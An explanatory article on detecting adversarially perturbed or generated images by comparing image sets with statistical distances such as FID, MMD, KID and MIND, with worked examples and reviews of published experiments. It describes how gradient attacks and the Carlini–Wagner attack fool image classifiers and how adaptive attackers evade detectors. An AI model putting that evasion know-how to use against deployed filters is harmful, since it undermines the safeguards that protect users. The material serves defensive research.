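# Detecting adversarially edited or generated images with distributional distance measures

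## Adversarial images, generated images and the comparison of sets

A distributional distance measures how far apart two probability distributions are, using a sample from each to estimate it. Applied to images, it compares two collections as wholes rather than image by image. Researchers designed the best-known image distances mostly to grade image generators, reasoning that a good generator's output, taken together, should resemble a collection of photographs. Some researchers have also proposed using these distances to detect tampered or generated images. A defender keeps a reference set of images trusted to be genuine and measures how far a suspect set lies from it. A large distance would suggest that the suspect set contains tampered or generated images.

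### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered so that a model gets it wrong while a person would still judge it correctly. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) gives the example of a panda photograph that an image classifier labels correctly. After a small, carefully computed change to the pixels, the classifier gives a wrong answer, although the two pictures look identical.

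Let x be the original image, y its correct label and f the classifier. The attacker looks for an altered image x' such that f(x') ≠ y and ‖x' − x‖ ≤ ε, where ε bounds the size of the change. For small colour photographs, the most common bound is 8/255 on every pixel value, which Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) also use in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. Image files usually store the red, green and blue of each pixel as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so a value of 120 can change to anything from 112 to 128. Other work bounds the Euclidean length of the whole change, which allows large changes to a few pixels if the rest stay the same.

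An attacker with access to the classifier can find x' with little work. Classifiers are trained using a loss, a number that grows as their answers get worse. The gradient of the loss shows, for each pixel value, whether raising or lowering it would make the answer worse. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2021) reviews attacks including the fast gradient sign method, which moves every pixel value by ε in the direction that increases the loss: x' = x + ε · sign(∇ℓ(x, y)). Each change is tiny, but thousands of them act together to increase the loss. Stronger attacks repeat the step many times with smaller changes.

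Salvatore and colleagues report on a network that classifies 94.78% of ordinary test images correctly but has a robust accuracy of 0%. For every image the network had classified correctly, their attack programs found an alteration within the allowed bound that made it misclassify the image. They attribute this to the geometry of the network's classes. The images it confidently assigns to one class spread across about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions of the space of small colour pictures, while real photographs of that class spread across about 10 by the same measure. An image that the network would label a cat therefore lies very close to any picture. Other explanations exist. After more than a decade of work, no network matches the robustness of human vision.

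The bound ε stands in for the condition that matters, that human judgement stays the same. *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (2026) writes this condition as h(x) = h(x'), where h is the human observer. Many changes satisfy it but exceed any small bound on the pixels, such as cropping a photograph of a face in a way that leaves the person easily recognisable.

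Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, argue that such visible edits are closer to what real attackers do. In their example, a pirate streaming a pay-per-view boxing match can evade a copyright filter by cropping the picture or filming a television screen, because viewers who want to see the fight will tolerate the changes. According to *SoK* (2024), research first concentrated on invisible or content-preserving changes and only more recently turned to attackers with more freedom. The limited evidence from the field supports Gilmer and colleagues. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes a study in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of phishing web pages had marked as uncertain. They found 100 adversarial examples, made by cropping, masking and blurring, with no sign of the optimisation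 methods common in the research literature.

### Generated images

A generated image is one that a generative model produced in whole or in part. It need not have an original x, so no bound on the change applies to it. It also need not fool a classifier, since a classifier can correctly label a synthetic picture of a cat as "cat".

The two categories overlap when someone uses a generated image to deceive a system. NIST reports that the identity service ID.me recorded more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face checks in the second half of 2020, including deepfakes, masks and pictures of other people. Gilmer and colleagues would count such a deepfake as adversarial, because their wider definition covers any input an attacker designs to cause a mistake. The narrower definition, which requires an altered original that people still judge the same way, is more useful for detection because a small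 perturbation and a wholly synthetic picture leave different traces.

### Images as samples from a distribution

A computer stores a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels as a list of 3,072 numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with 3,072 dimensions. *A Practical Guide to Sample-based Statistical Distances for Evaluating Generative Models* (Bischoff, Darcher and colleagues, 2024) depicts a collection of X-rays in this way, with one point for each X-ray and one dimension for each pixel. A hospital's scanner, its patients and the habits of its radiographers make some pictures common and others practically impossible, and a probability distribution describes which are common and which are not. Nobody can write that distribution down, and the hospital has only a sample from it, the X-rays in its archive.

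Treating a collection of images as a sample normally means assuming that they are independent draws from one source. Frames of a single video are not independent, so a thousand of them carry far less information than a thousand unrelated photographs.

Comparing raw pixels works poorly because shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel changes most of its pixel values but almost nothing that a person would notice. Many methods therefore first pass each image through a trained network and keep the list of numbers it computes, called the image's embedding. CLIP, a widely used model, computes embeddings for images and captions in the same space, so a program can score how well an image fits a phrase. Salvatore and colleagues report that ordinary photographs score about 0.3 against a vague phrase such as "an image of a cat", while white noise still scores about 0.25.

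Once each image is mapped to an embedding, two image sets can be compared by the distance between their sets of embeddings. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares the means and covariances of the two sets, and the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares average similarities within and between them. MMD can also be computed directly on pixels. Information that the embedding discards does not affect embedding-based distances, since two images with the same embedding count as the same image.

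### The two-sample test

Two finite samples almost never match exactly, even when they come from the same source, so the distance between them is hard to interpret without knowing how large it would be by chance. A two-sample test compares the observed distance with the distances expected by chance.

Suppose a shopkeeper buys eggs from one farm and suspects that a new crate came from somewhere else. The shopkeeper weighs twenty eggs from the old supply and twenty from the crate and finds that the averages differ by 3 grams. The null hypothesis is that both lots come from the same population of eggs. To estimate how often chance alone would produce such a difference, the shopkeeper writes the forty weights on slips of paper, shuffles them, deals them into two piles of twenty and compares the averages. Out of 1,000 shuffles, 12 give a difference of 3 grams or more. The p-value, the probability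 of a difference at least this large if the null hypothesis is true, is about 0.012. This is below 0.05, so if the shopkeeper chose that threshold beforehand, the shopkeeper rejects the null hypothesis.

Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, describe the same procedure in general form. The tester chooses a threshold α, computes the test statistic and its p-value, and rejects the null hypothesis if the p-value is below α. They also name two types of error. A type I error is rejecting the null hypothesis when both samples come from the same distribution, and α is the upper limit on its probability. For example, a shopkeeper who tests one honest crate a day at α = 0.05 will wrongly accuse the farm about 18 times a year. A type II error is failing to reject the null hypothesis when the distributions differ, and test power is the probability of avoiding that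 error.

Power rises with the number of eggs and the size of the difference, and it also depends on the choice of statistic. If the other farm's eggs have the same average weight but vary widely in size, a comparison of averages will probably miss the difference however many eggs the shopkeeper weighs. Failing to reject the null hypothesis therefore does not prove that the samples share a source.

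For images, the test compares embeddings or pixels instead of weights, and it uses a distance instead of the difference in averages. The cap on false alarms still applies. In *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017) tested clean data at a threshold of 0.05, and about 95% of the batches passed. Some tests compute their p-values from a formula that holds only for large samples. *Learning Kernel Tests Without Data Splitting* (2020) recommends checking such tests by merging the two samples, repeatedly splitting them again at random, and counting how often the test reports a difference. If this happens much more often than α allows, the formula is unreliable for samples of that size.

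A two-sample test can reject even when there is no attacker. Gretton (2023), in *Kernel Methods for Two-Sample and Goodness-Of-Fit Testing*, gives the real-life example of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, and CIFAR-10.1, a later set built to match it. The two sets may differ significantly even though all the photographs are genuine.

### What a defender wants to know

A dataset curator who has gathered 50,000 pictures from the web to train a model can use a two-sample test to check whether the collection contains foreign images, but a positive result does not identify them. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that their test can reveal an attack but cannot pick out the manipulated inputs. Foreign pictures are also harder to detect when they make up a small share of the collection. If 50 of the 50,000 are foreign, they shift the average of any feature by a thousandth of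 what a wholly foreign collection would.

An upload filter on a social network has to accept or block each picture as it arrives, so it needs to identify which images are foreign. Gilmer and colleagues describe a harasser who posts compromising pictures of someone and edits them to get past such a filter. Testing the day's uploads as a set would not stop this person, because it would not show which pictures to block. Research on single images therefore tests how well a detector classifies each one. *A Comprehensive Dataset for Human vs. AI Generated Image Detection* (2026) presents 96,000 real and generated images, with each generated image made from the caption of a real one so that detectors cannot rely on differences in subject matter. A standard network scored 0.80 at separating real from generated pictures and 0.45 at identifying the generator.

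A hospital that runs a classifier on its scans most needs to know whether an image will lead the classifier to a wrong answer. This is different from whether the image is unlike those in its archive. The classifier may correctly read images from a new scanner even if they are unlike anything in the archive, and an attacker's change to an image may alter a diagnosis while barely affecting the statistics of the set.

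Measurements by Grosse and colleagues on handwritten digits show that ordinary edits can raise the MMD more than an attack does, and that an attack can fail to raise it. The MMD between unaltered test digits and the training digits was 0.105. A weak gradient attack raised it to 0.281, but mirroring the digits raised it to 0.306 and blurring them raised it to 1.021. An attack on a decision tree, a simpler kind of classifier, changed one pixel on average and left the MMD at 0.1, no higher than for clean digits.

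### The hope behind distributional detection

Grosse and colleagues argue for distributional detection by contradiction. A classifier does well on images from its training distribution but fails on adversarial examples. If adversarial examples followed that distribution, the classifier would get them right. They must therefore follow a different distribution, and a two-sample test given enough of them will detect the difference. Most of what follows examines whether such detection works for altered and generated images.

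The argument is not quite rigorous for individual images, because even a good classifier misclassifies some genuine ones, so a single error proves nothing about an image's origin. It works better for sets. A classifier that misclassifies 5% of genuine images should misclassify roughly 5% of any other set from the same source, so a large set on which it is nearly always wrong almost certainly comes from a different distribution. This shows only that the distributions differ, and a particular test may still fail to detect the difference.

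No fixed number of images is always enough to detect a difference between two distributions. Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012) prove this in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test* with a construction that applies to every two-sample test. Suppose the tester examines 100 images at a time. Someone draws 10,000 genuine images once, then builds every suspect set by picking 100 at random from that fixed stock, with replacement. The stock differs from the genuine distribution because it holds only 10,000 images. Yet in more than six cases out of ten, the 100 picks contain no repeats, and they are then an ordinary genuine sample that no test can tell apart from any other. A large enough stock brings the chance of no repeats as close to certainty as desired. Guaranteeing detection at a given sample size therefore requires an assumption about what sort of difference to expect.

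An attacker can try to break that assumption. An adaptive attacker knows the detector and takes it into account. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) requires that the attack come after the defenders have completely specified their defence, and that only the agreed limits on the attacker's powers restrict it. Aldahdooh and colleagues distinguish attackers who are unaware of the detector, those who know its type, and those who know it in full. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) explains that an attacker with full knowledge writes a new loss function that covers both fooling the classifier and evading the detector, then uses it to generate adversarial examples.

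Defences against such attackers have a poor record. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) bypassed thirteen published defences, even though the designers had tried adaptive attacks of their own.

Gilmer and colleagues argue that distributional detection depends heavily on whether the attacker or the defender moves first. If the attacker commits to a fixed procedure, the altered images follow a fixed distribution, and the defender can collect samples and learn to recognise them. There is no static distribution to detect when the procedure depends on the defender's model.

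## How the distance between two image sets is computed

Comparing a suspect set of images with a reference set takes five steps. A program preprocesses the images to the same size and format, embeds each one as a list of numbers, summarises the embeddings in each set, and computes a distance between the two summaries. Finally, calibration establishes how large a distance chance alone would produce. The distances below differ mainly in how they summarise and compare the embeddings. Any of them can use the same preprocessing, embeddings and calibration.

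### Preprocessing and embedding

Most published image distances use Inception-v3, a network trained to sort photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. The program resizes each image to the network's fixed input size and runs the network on it. It keeps the 2,048 numbers that the network computes just before predicting a class and discards the prediction.

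Bischoff and colleagues note that FID is sensitive to how images were resized and compressed. If the reference photographs come straight from a camera and the suspect ones went through a messaging app, part of the distance comes from the app's compression. Running both sets through the same program is necessary but cannot undo earlier compression. The software version also affects the score. Chen (2026), in *What FID Hides*, used two standard implementations of Inception for different experiments and compared scores only within each.

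### The Fréchet Inception Distance

FID summarises each set by the mean of its embeddings, μ, and their covariance matrix, Σ, which records how much each of the 2,048 numbers varies and how each pair of them varies together. The distance is

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries and the exponent ½ denotes a matrix square root. The first term grows when the average embedding shifts, and the second when the spread or the correlations change.

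With a single feature, the formula reduces to (μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)², where μ is the mean and σ is the standard deviation. Suppose the feature has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in the reference set, and mean 0.2 and standard deviation 1.1 in the suspect set. The difference in means contributes 0.2² = 0.04, the difference in standard deviations contributes 0.1² = 0.01, and the FID is 0.05.

The formula comes from optimal transport, the study of how to move one pile of material into the shape of another with the least effort. The 2-Wasserstein distance applies this idea to probability distributions, with effort measured by the squared distance travelled. It is slow to compute and hard to estimate in 2,048 dimensions, but its square has the exact formula above if both distributions are Gaussian (bell-shaped). FID therefore treats the embeddings as Gaussian. Real embeddings are not, and Bińkowski,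 Sutherland and colleagues (2018) point out in *Demystifying MMD GANs* that Inception features are never negative and that about 2% of them are exactly zero. Two sets with equal means and covariances have an FID of zero however much they differ in other ways, which an attacker can exploit.

The covariance matrix has about 2.1 million distinct entries, and estimating them takes many images. Berthet, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *MIND* that the estimated matrix is rank-deficient when there are 2,048 images or fewer. It then shows no variation along some directions, only because there are too few images to reveal any.

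### The maximum mean discrepancy

MMD compares the averages of many features at once. Bischoff and colleagues start with the simplest case, where the only feature is x itself and the MMD is the difference between the two means, which is 0.2 in the example above. Adding x² as a second feature makes the MMD sensitive to spread as well, because the average of x² equals the squared mean plus the variance. That average is 1 in the reference set and 0.04 + 1.21 = 1.25 in the suspect set, so the squared MMD becomes 0.2² + 0.25² = 0.1025. Adding x³, x⁴ and so on would capture finer differences in shape, but the list of possible features is infinite.

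A kernel is a function k(x, y) that gives the inner product of two images' feature lists without writing the lists out, even when they are infinitely long. The most common choice is the Gaussian kernel, k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²). It equals 1 for identical embeddings and falls towards 0 as they move apart, so it works as a similarity score. The bandwidth σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. The Gaussian kernel is characteristic, meaning that the MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

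For m reference images x and n suspect images y, the usual estimate is

MMD² = [1/(m(m − 1))] Σ(i≠j) k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + [1/(n(n − 1))] Σ(i≠j) k(yᵢ, yⱼ) − [2/(mn)] Σ(i,j) k(xᵢ, yⱼ)

The first term is the average similarity between two different reference images, and the second is the same average for the suspect images. The third subtracts twice the average similarity between a reference image and a suspect image. If both sets come from the same distribution, a reference image and a suspect image are on average as similar as two images from the same set, so the terms cancel.

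For example, suppose two reference images have one-number embeddings 0 and 1, two suspect images have embeddings 3 and 4, and the bandwidth is 1. The two images in each set are 1 apart, so their similarity is exp(−½) ≈ 0.607. The four cross-pairs are 3, 4, 2 and 3 apart, and their average similarity is about 0.039. The squared MMD is 0.607 + 0.607 − 2 × 0.039 ≈ 1.13.

The formula leaves out the pairing of each image with itself, which always has similarity 1 under the Gaussian kernel and would inflate the distance. This makes the estimate unbiased, meaning it equals the true value on average. The true distance between sets from the same source is zero, so their estimates fall on both sides of zero and small negative values are normal.

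The MMD approaches zero if the bandwidth σ is so small that no two images count as similar, or so large that all of them do. The common median heuristic sets σ to the median distance between points in the pooled sets. Chen tested a related kernel statistic at the median bandwidth and at 0.175 times the median. The median bandwidth detected a shift of the mean in 85% of trials, while the smaller one did poorly. The smaller bandwidth detected a change in the nonlinear relations between features in 94% of trials. No single bandwidth is best for every kind of difference, so some tests learn the kernel from data.

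### KID and CMMD

Bińkowski and colleagues introduced the Kernel Inception Distance (KID) as a replacement for FID. KID is the squared MMD of Inception embeddings with the kernel k(x, y) = (x·y/d + 1)³, where x·y is the inner product of the two embeddings and d is their length, 2,048. The kernel has no bandwidth to choose. Because the kernel is cubic, KID compares the skewness (lopsidedness) of the two distributions as well as their means and covariances.

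The number of image pairs grows with the square of the number of images, so programs usually compute KID on small subsets and average the results. Bińkowski and colleagues averaged over 100 random subsets of 1,000 images. *The DynaCell Evaluation Suite for Dynamic 3D Virtual Staining of Live Cells* (2026), which evaluates computer-predicted microscope images, follows the same procedure. It warns that a low KID does not prove that two distributions match, because differences in moments above the third order do not affect the score.

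Jayasumana, Ramalingam and colleagues (2024) changed both the embedding and the kernel in *Rethinking FID*. Their distance, CMMD, is the MMD between CLIP embeddings with a Gaussian kernel, so it assumes nothing about the shape of the distributions and compares more than their first three moments. They argue that Inception represents the varied output of modern text-to-image models poorly and that FID needs too many images. *M3-Score* (2026), a study of generated radiology images, describes CMMD as consistent in cases where FID contradicted human raters or even improved when the images were distorted. It adds that CLIP is a less obvious choice for X-rays because it was trained mainly on natural images.

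### Energy distance and sliced Wasserstein distance

The energy distance uses plain distances between embeddings instead of similarities:

D = E‖X − Y‖ − ½E‖X − X'‖ − ½E‖Y − Y'‖

E denotes an average, X and X' are independent draws from the first distribution, and Y and Y' are independent draws from the second. For the four images above, the average distance between the sets is 3 and the distance within each is 1, so D = 3 − ½ − ½ = 2. The energy distance is an MMD whose kernel is built from distances. It has no bandwidth, and like the Gaussian MMD, it is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

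The Wasserstein distance can also be computed directly from the image embeddings, without the Gaussian shortcut. The program pairs each reference image with one suspect image so that the total squared distance between partners is as small as possible. The standard exact method takes time proportional to the cube of the number of images. With one-number embeddings, however, the best pairing matches the two sets in sorted order, starting with the smallest in each. In the example, 0 is paired with 3 and 1 with 4, so the average squared distance is 9.

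Berthet and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, built the Monge Inception Distance (MIND) on this fact in May 2026. The program draws a random direction u in the embedding space and projects every embedding onto it, which turns each image into a single number. It sorts the numbers from each set, pairs them in order, and averages the squared differences. It then repeats this for M random directions and averages again:

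MIND = [3d/(nM)] Σᵢ Σⱼ (sort(uᵢ·X)ⱼ − sort(uᵢ·Y)ⱼ)²

n is the number of images in each set, i indexes the directions, and j indexes positions in the sorted lists. Between 100 and 1,000 directions are enough. The factor 3d, about 6,000 for Inception, only brings the values close to the scale of FID.

Averaging over random directions, known as slicing, works poorly when two distributions differ along only a few directions, because nearly all random directions miss the difference. Bischoff and colleagues drew 10,000 samples from a Gaussian distribution and shifted one coordinate by one standard deviation. As they raised the number of coordinates towards 1,000, the sliced Wasserstein distance and an MMD with a fixed bandwidth no longer detected the shift, but a classifier trained to tell the two samples apart still did.

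### Why a raw distance is not an alarm

Two small sets of genuine images can have a high FID, so a high value alone does not show that a suspect set contains foreign images. Chen measured an FID of 58.6 between two sets of 512 genuine ImageNet photographs. On CIFAR-10, the FID between genuine sets was roughly inversely proportional to the number of images: 24.3 with 2,000 images in each set, 19.5 with 2,500, and 1.99 with 25,000.

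FID is never negative, so chance differences between two samples from the same distribution can only push it up. If two samples of 60 numbers come from the same bell curve with standard deviation 1, chance differences between their means add about 2/60 to the FID on average, and those between their standard deviations add about 1/60. The total is 0.05, the same value as in the earlier example, where the two distributions really were different. Inception embeddings have 2,048 means and about two million covariances, and the chance differences in all of them add up.

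Bińkowski and colleagues proved that FID has no unbiased estimator, so no correction can remove this bias completely. When they compared the CIFAR-10 training and test images, FID was still about 8.1 with 10,000 images, while KID was practically zero with 2,000. Repeated FID estimates also agree closely, which can make a badly biased value look reliable. In one constructed example, FID estimates wrongly ranked which of two distributions was closer to a third, even with 50,000 samples.

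The size of the bias also depends on the embedding and the images, so no universal threshold exists. With 2,500 genuine images per set, Chen measured an FID of 19.5 on CIFAR-10 and 25.9 on Tiny-ImageNet. Compressing the embeddings from 2,048 numbers to 128 lowered the CIFAR-10 value to 2.5. With the same compression but the DINO network instead of Inception, the CIFAR-10 value was 76.5.

KID and other unbiased MMD estimators remove the systematic error, but they still need calibration because their estimates for genuine sets scatter around zero, and the defender needs to know how widely. MIND sums squared differences, so, like FID, it is above zero for almost any two finite sets.

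### Turning a distance into a p-value

The shopkeeper's shuffling test works equally well for images, with embeddings in place of the slips of paper. If the program shuffles them B times, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of shuffles with a distance at least as large as the observed one) / (B + 1)

The 1 added to the numerator and denominator of the p-value counts the real division into reference and suspect images. If both sets come from the same source, that division is one more random arrangement. Counting it also prevents a p-value of zero, which no finite number of shuffles could justify. With 499 shuffles the smallest possible p-value is 0.002, and with 99 it is 0.01.

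The four-image example shows why small sets cannot give a low p-value. There are only six ways to label two of the images "reference" and two "suspect". Two of them give the observed squared MMD of 1.13: the real labelling and the same split with the labels swapped. The other four give negative values. The p-value is therefore 2/6, or 0.33, and it would be no smaller however far the suspect images lay from the reference images. Two sets of ten images can be labelled in 184,756 ways, so programs sample the labellings instead of listing them all.

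This procedure works for any distance, including a biased one, because the shuffled sets have the same sizes as the real ones and a similar bias. Chen checked the false-alarm rate for a new score, ZID, which combines six statistics. In 500 comparisons of two genuine sets of 200 images, the test rejected 4.8% at a threshold of 0.05 and 1.0% at a threshold of 0.01. The amount of computation depends on the distance. For MMD, the program can compute all pairwise similarities once and reuse them in every shuffle, whereas FID needs new covariance matrices and a new matrix square root each time.

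Calibration controls false alarms, but the choice of distance determines which differences the test detects. Chen altered the Inception embeddings of real CIFAR-10 photographs in four ways and ran permutation tests on sets of 200. The table gives the share of trials in which each test found a difference at a threshold of 0.05.

| Change to the suspect set | FID | KID | MIND | ZID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
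| Spread around the mean reduced by 5% | 8% | 6% | 18% | 97% |
| Random noise added to every feature | 7% | 7% | 5% | 68% |
| Mean shifted along the main direction of variation | 67% | 97% | 93% | 91% |
| Two of the ten classes removed | 93% | 88% | 83% | 85% |

FID and KID detected the first two changes barely more often than the 5% expected from false alarms. For MMD-type distances, Chen attributes this to adding the two within-set similarities. When the suspect set contracts, its images are more alike than those in a shuffled set, while the reference images are less alike, so the two effects largely cancel in the sum. ZID also uses the difference between the two similarities, where the effects reinforce each other. Chen chose the types of change and designed the winning score, so the table is better evidence that FID and KID miss certain changes than that ZID is better in general.

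### How many images each distance needs

Berthet and colleagues measured how many images MIND and FID need to distinguish generated pictures from genuine ones. They trained a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture step by step, on ImageNet photographs reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. They then repeatedly drew two sets of genuine images and one set of generated images, with the same number of images in each. They counted an error when the distance between the two genuine sets was at least as large as the distance between a genuine set and the generated set. MIND needed about 5,000 images per set to separate the two cases reliably, while FID needed more than 10,000.

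These figures depend on the generator. Bischoff and colleagues ran a similar comparison with another diffusion model and found that FID clearly separated generated images from genuine ones when the sets held more than about 2,000 images, while the sliced Wasserstein distance did so with fewer. The sliced distance did better in both experiments, but neither shows how many images would be enough for an unknown generator. An error rate for ranking two distances also differs from test power at a fixed false-alarm rate.

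Berthet and colleagues tested whether MIND, FID and a Gaussian-kernel MMD correctly ranked how heavily sets of images had been altered. They blurred genuine images, pasted faint squares onto them, or replaced between 1% and 10% of them with photographs of celebrities' faces. With 5,000 images or more, MIND and MMD performed equally well, and FID did worse on all three tasks.

On Google's TPUv4 chips, computing MIND from 5,000 embeddings was more than 100 times faster than computing FID, and it needed less than a tenth of the working memory of either FID or MMD. The timing excludes producing the embeddings. A defender has to embed each image only once, so the speed matters most in a permutation test, which computes the distance hundreds of times.

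### How the embedding limits the comparison

Networks preserve different features of an image in their embeddings, so the choice of network affects which differences a distance can measure. *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* (Stein, Cresswell and colleagues, 2023) mapped which parts of a picture most affect the Fréchet distance under various networks. With Inception, the influential regions matched the ImageNet class the network predicted. In portraits they usually lay outside the face, and in bedrooms they covered a single object. With CLIP, they were mainly on the main objects, such as the eyes and lips in portraits or the bed in bedrooms. With DINOv2, which was trained on images without labels, the overall structure of the picture mattered as well as its main objects. Texture and shape had more influence with networks trained to fill in hidden patches of an image.

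The same team tested whether this matters for grading generators. More than 1,000 paid participants made 207,000 judgements about whether single images were real or generated, covering 41 generators. On three of the four image collections, participants mistook images from diffusion models for real ones most often. Yet FID often ranked diffusion models below generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older type of generator trained against a second network that learns to tell generated images from real ones. Replacing Inception with DINOv2 resolved the disagreement. Changing the formula didn't help, because the Fréchet distance and the kernel distance ranked the generators almost identically when they used the same embedding.

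The choice of distance formula can affect the result even when the embeddings are the same. Bischoff and colleagues compared ImageNet photographs of dogs with photographs of other things, using Inception embeddings throughout. Dogs and non-dogs were further apart than two sets of the same kind when measured by the sliced Wasserstein distance, MMD or a trained classifier. But FID was higher between two sets of non-dogs than between dogs and non-dogs.

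Matching human judgement is a sensible goal for grading generators but a doubtful one for detecting adversarial examples, because an embedding that discards details people overlook could also discard the perturbation.

*Fréchet Radiomic Distance (FRD)* (Konz, Osuala and colleagues, 2024) describes each medical scan by 464 radiomic features instead of features from a trained network. Radiology researchers defined these measurements of brightness and texture by hand. The method computes many of them after filters have separated fine detail from coarse. It rescales every feature by its mean and spread in the reference set, then takes the logarithm of the Fréchet distance.

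In one experiment, Konz and colleagues used several models to convert magnetic resonance scans of the lower spine into the style of CT scans. One model scored best on FID, KID and CMMD even though its images had visibly lost bone structure and a program that outlines bones performed worst on them. That model did not score best on the radiomic distance, or on the Fréchet distance with an Inception network trained on radiology images, so the misleading scores probably came from the natural-image embeddings. The radiomic distance also responded more strongly than nearly all the others to the faintest gradient attacks on medical images, possibly because of its features that isolate fine detail.

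Hand-defined features also reduced the number of images needed. The radiomic distance stayed stable with as few as 10 images, while FID moved away from its large-sample value as the sets shrank. Konz and colleagues attribute this stability to a few features dominating the result, so that far fewer covariances matter. The radiomic distance could therefore miss a change confined to the other features.

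## Testing a batch of images for adversarial perturbations

Since 2017, researchers have disagreed about whether a two-sample test using the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can detect adversarial examples in a batch of images. The MMD is a distance computed from average similarities within and between two sets. Grosse and colleagues reported success in 2017 with batches of 10 to 100 images. Later that year, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner found in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* that the same test missed a stronger attack. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2021) replied in *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks* that both teams had used a weak version of the test.

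### Detection in small batches

In arguing that adversarial examples must follow a different distribution, Grosse and colleagues distinguish the real distribution of each class, such as handwritten sevens, from the approximation that the classifier learns from a limited number of examples. An adversarial seven is still a seven, so it belongs to the real class, but it falls outside the learned approximation. A defender's test, however, compares suspect images with genuine ones, which are samples from the real distribution. The argument therefore doesn't establish whether a practical number of images would reveal a difference, so Grosse and colleagues tested this experimentally.

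Only one of their three datasets, MNIST, contains images. It is a standard collection of greyscale handwritten digits, 28 by 28 pixels each. The others are DREBIN, which describes 129,013 Android apps by yes-or-no features, and MicroRNA, which contains measurements on 3,966 blood samples from people with and without breast cancer.

The test used a Gaussian kernel on the raw input values, so it needed no access to the classifier. Grosse and colleagues resampled the data 10,000 times to estimate how large the MMD would be by chance. They counted an attack as confidently detected only if all 200 repetitions of the test rejected the null hypothesis at a threshold of 0.05. The table gives the smallest batch size at which this happened for each attack. The saliency-map attack changes the most influential features one at a time, and the last two attacks target a linear classifier and a decision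 tree.

| Data | Fast gradient sign | Saliency map | Linear classifier | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 50 | 100 | 10 | not detected with 500 |
| Android apps | 50 | 50 | 10 | 50 |
| Blood samples | 50 | 10 | not tested | 50 |

The attacks the test detected most easily made large changes. The gradient attack on digits shifted every pixel by 0.275 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 70/255, which is nearly nine times the usual bound of 8/255 for small photographs. The saliency-map attack altered about 16 pixels per digit and took twice as many examples to detect. The decision-tree attack altered one pixel, and the test missed it even with 500 examples. The app results provide little evidence about images because two of the attacks turn yes-or-no features into fractions, which Grosse and colleagues admit are simple to spot.

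They also tested each class separately. When they grouped the altered digits by the true class of the original, they needed only 50 examples of the saliency-map attack to detect it, instead of 100. A defender usually can't group images this way, because they know only the label the classifier assigned, which is wrong when an attack succeeds. For the decision-tree attack, one way of grouping the digits worked with 50 examples and the other failed, but the paper's text and table contradict each other about which one worked.

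According to a footnote in the paper, which cites Carlini and Wagner, attacks based on optimisation defeat the approach but require more computation.

### The replication with a stronger attack

Carlini and Wagner used an attack of their own design that searches for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label t. It minimises

‖x' − x‖² + c · max(max(i≠t) Z(x')ᵢ − Z(x')ₜ, −κ)

where Z(x')ᵢ is the classifier's raw score for class i. The first term keeps the altered image close to the original. The second falls as the score for t overtakes that of its nearest rival, and stops falling once t leads by κ. The attack program tries different values of the constant c to find one that changes the label with as little distortion as possible.

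Shifting every pixel of a 784-pixel digit image by 0.275 changes the image by a Euclidean distance of 7.7. Carlini and Wagner's attack on an ordinary digit classifier changed images by an average distance of 2.05.

Carlini and Wagner first confirmed that the MMD test accepted two random samples of genuine images as coming from the same distribution. They then replaced one sample with adversarial examples, which they had generated without taking the detector into account. The test failed to reject the null hypothesis with 100 digits, and on CIFAR-10 even with 10,000 photographs, the entire test set. They concluded that statistical tests would need significant modification to detect adversarial examples.

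The CIFAR-10 result is the stronger of the two, since few defenders could collect more than 10,000 suspect images. A batch of somewhat more than 100 digit images might still have revealed the attack.

The strength of the attack is only part of the explanation. Gao and colleagues repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 with six attacks, including the fast gradient sign method, and the Gaussian test failed again. Its success on digits did not carry over to small colour photographs with smaller perturbations.

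### A kernel that uses the classifier's embedding

Gao and colleagues trace the failure to the kernel, its bandwidth and the shuffling procedure. A Gaussian kernel on pixels treats differences in all directions alike, so it needs many images to detect one confined to a few. Neither earlier team had tuned the bandwidth for test power. Shuffling also assumes that the images are independent, and adversarial examples may not be.

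Their replacement is the semantic-aware MMD, or SAMMD. It takes each image's embedding from the second-to-last layer of a classifier trained on genuine images, which in most of the experiments is also the classifier under attack. The kernel is

k(x, y) = [(1 − ε₀) · s(x, y) + ε₀] · q(x, y)

where s is a Gaussian similarity between the two embeddings, q is a Gaussian similarity between the two images themselves, and ε₀ is a number between 0 and 1, unrelated to the bound ε on the perturbation. Including q and ε₀ keeps the kernel characteristic, like the plain Gaussian kernel.

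An adversarial copy of a cat photograph that the classifier labels a truck has nearly the same pixels as the original, so q might be 0.95. The embeddings of the two images are far apart, so s might be 0.05. With ε₀ = 0.1, the kernel gives (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1) × 0.95 ≈ 0.14. A kernel on pixels alone would give 0.95, which means the two images would count as almost the same.

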